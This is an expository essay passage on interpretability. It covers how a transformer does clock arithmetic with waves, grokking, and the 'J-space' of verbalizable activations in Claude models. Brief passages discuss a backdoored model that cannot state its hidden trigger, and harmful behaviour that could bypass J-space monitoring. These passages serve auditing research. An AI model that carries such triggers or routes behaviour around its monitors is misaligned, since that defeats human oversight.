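Another small network is easier to describe in mathematics than in everyday English. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, the network added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

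A clock hand shows why waves are useful here. Adding hours on a clock means adding rotations, and a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. We can describe the hand's position by the cosine and sine of its angle, which rise and fall like waves as the hand turns. To add a and b, the network does the following:

- It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how fast the hand turns.
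- It combines these to get the position after both rotations, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine.
- It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

One hand isn't enough. With k = 14, the hand turns about 44.6° for each hour, so after eight hours it has made almost a full turn. An answer wrong by 8 would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the one wrong by 8 about 1.4.

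*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states the central idea in plain English, which is that the network represents numbers as rotations and combines the rotations. We could add that it turns five dials at different speeds and picks the number that best matches all of them. That is a good explanation for most readers, but it doesn't let them work out how close a particular wrong answer comes. If we added the speeds and the scoring rule, we would be writing out the formula in words. The dials are also a metaphor, since the network only multiplies and adds numbers.

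The mathematics describes this method exactly but the network only approximately, with the formula accounting for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The missing 5% doesn't seem to help the network, because its predictions on new pairs improved slightly when the researchers replaced its scores with the formula's. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

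Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study training. For a long time, the network got the training pairs right and the others wrong, and then it abruptly improved on the others, a pattern called *grokking*. The researchers measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them. Someone who knew only about the dials would not have known to measure this. They found that the wave method had been developing gradually before the jump, which came later, as training removed the answers the network had memorized.

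Both descriptions apply to a limited range of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier evidence that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, so we can't assume that every network trained on this task uses dials.

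### What a model can put into words

We can trivially put any activation into words by reading out its thousands of numbers. Researchers who ask whether some information is unverbalizable usually mean something narrower, such as whether the model itself can express it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same blind spots as the model it explains, because it starts as a copy of that model. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a hidden trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though researchers can detect it by analyzing the network's mechanisms, and the NLA might be unable to state it too. This would be a serious limitation for an auditor, but not necessarily a limitation of language. If the trigger is a particular phrase, someone who has found it can explain the behavior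 in one sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation h affects the activation at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

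J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives every token a score. A high score means the activation tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. Each token therefore has a direction in activation space. The researchers call the set of combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the *J-space*.

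The J-space often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it contained "spider". When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

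Yet the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. The model also uses the rest of its activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the most active J-space directions left multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification almost unaffected, but badly impaired translation, sonnet writing and multi-step reasoning.

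So a model can use information without relying on the part of its activations it is ready to verbalize. This is a good reason not to treat the J-space, or a model's account of itself, as complete. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

People may still be able to describe what lies outside the J-space. In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. The researchers could still tell that the model was tracking the number of characters in each line. When they asked the model for this count, the count appeared in the J-space and the model answered correctly. So the same information can be verbalizable in one task and not in another. Many of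 the features outside the J-space concern grammar and other bookkeeping, which English already has words for.

A small share of the variance, such as this 10%, can have a large effect on the output. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of an unstated intermediate concept into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Replacing the small part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the larger part. When the researchers prevented the larger part from acting through the J-space, replacing it changed the answer as predicted only 6% of the time.

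Some of the remainder may be outside the J-space only because of how the researchers measured it. Their method finds concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept that takes a phrase to express may not appear at all. The method also lists words without showing how they are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess. Some of the lists made no sense to the researchers.

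### Combining words with other forms

An explanation doesn't have to be all words or all mathematics. Swartout's XPLAIN printed a formula for the dose with an English list of what each symbol meant, and most textbooks do something similar. The examples in this section suggest which form is best for which question:

| Question | Useful form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Words | The network adds two numbers on a clock with 113 hours |
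| What is the basic idea? | Words and a picture | It adds rotations, as with the hand of a clock |
| What exactly happens to this input? | Code or a formula | The scores for each possible answer to 100 + 50 |
| What would happen if we changed a part? | A formula, checked by an intervention | Without k = 35, the lead over an answer that is wrong by 8 falls from 3.6 to 1.6 |
| When does this plan apply? | Examples | Positions in which AlphaZero regroups on the queen's side |
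| Why is this move better than the obvious one? | Words and a diagram of moves | Regrouping keeps an advantage that capturing on h5 would lose |

The figures for k = 35 are again based on the assumption that all the frequencies count equally. An engineer who wants to modify the network needs that row, but someone who only wants to know what the network does can ignore it.

An account that mixes English and formulas also has to connect the two. The reader has to know that "how fast the hand turns" refers to k, or the English and the formula are two separate explanations. This connection also makes the English testable, because we can refute a claim about dials by removing frequencies only if we know which frequencies the dials stand for.

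Researchers can seldom write a formula or program that captures how a large language model reaches a conclusion. They may be able to say that a model treated a user as a native speaker of Russian, and show examples of when it does so, but they then have to test that description by checking its predictions against the model's behavior, one at a time.
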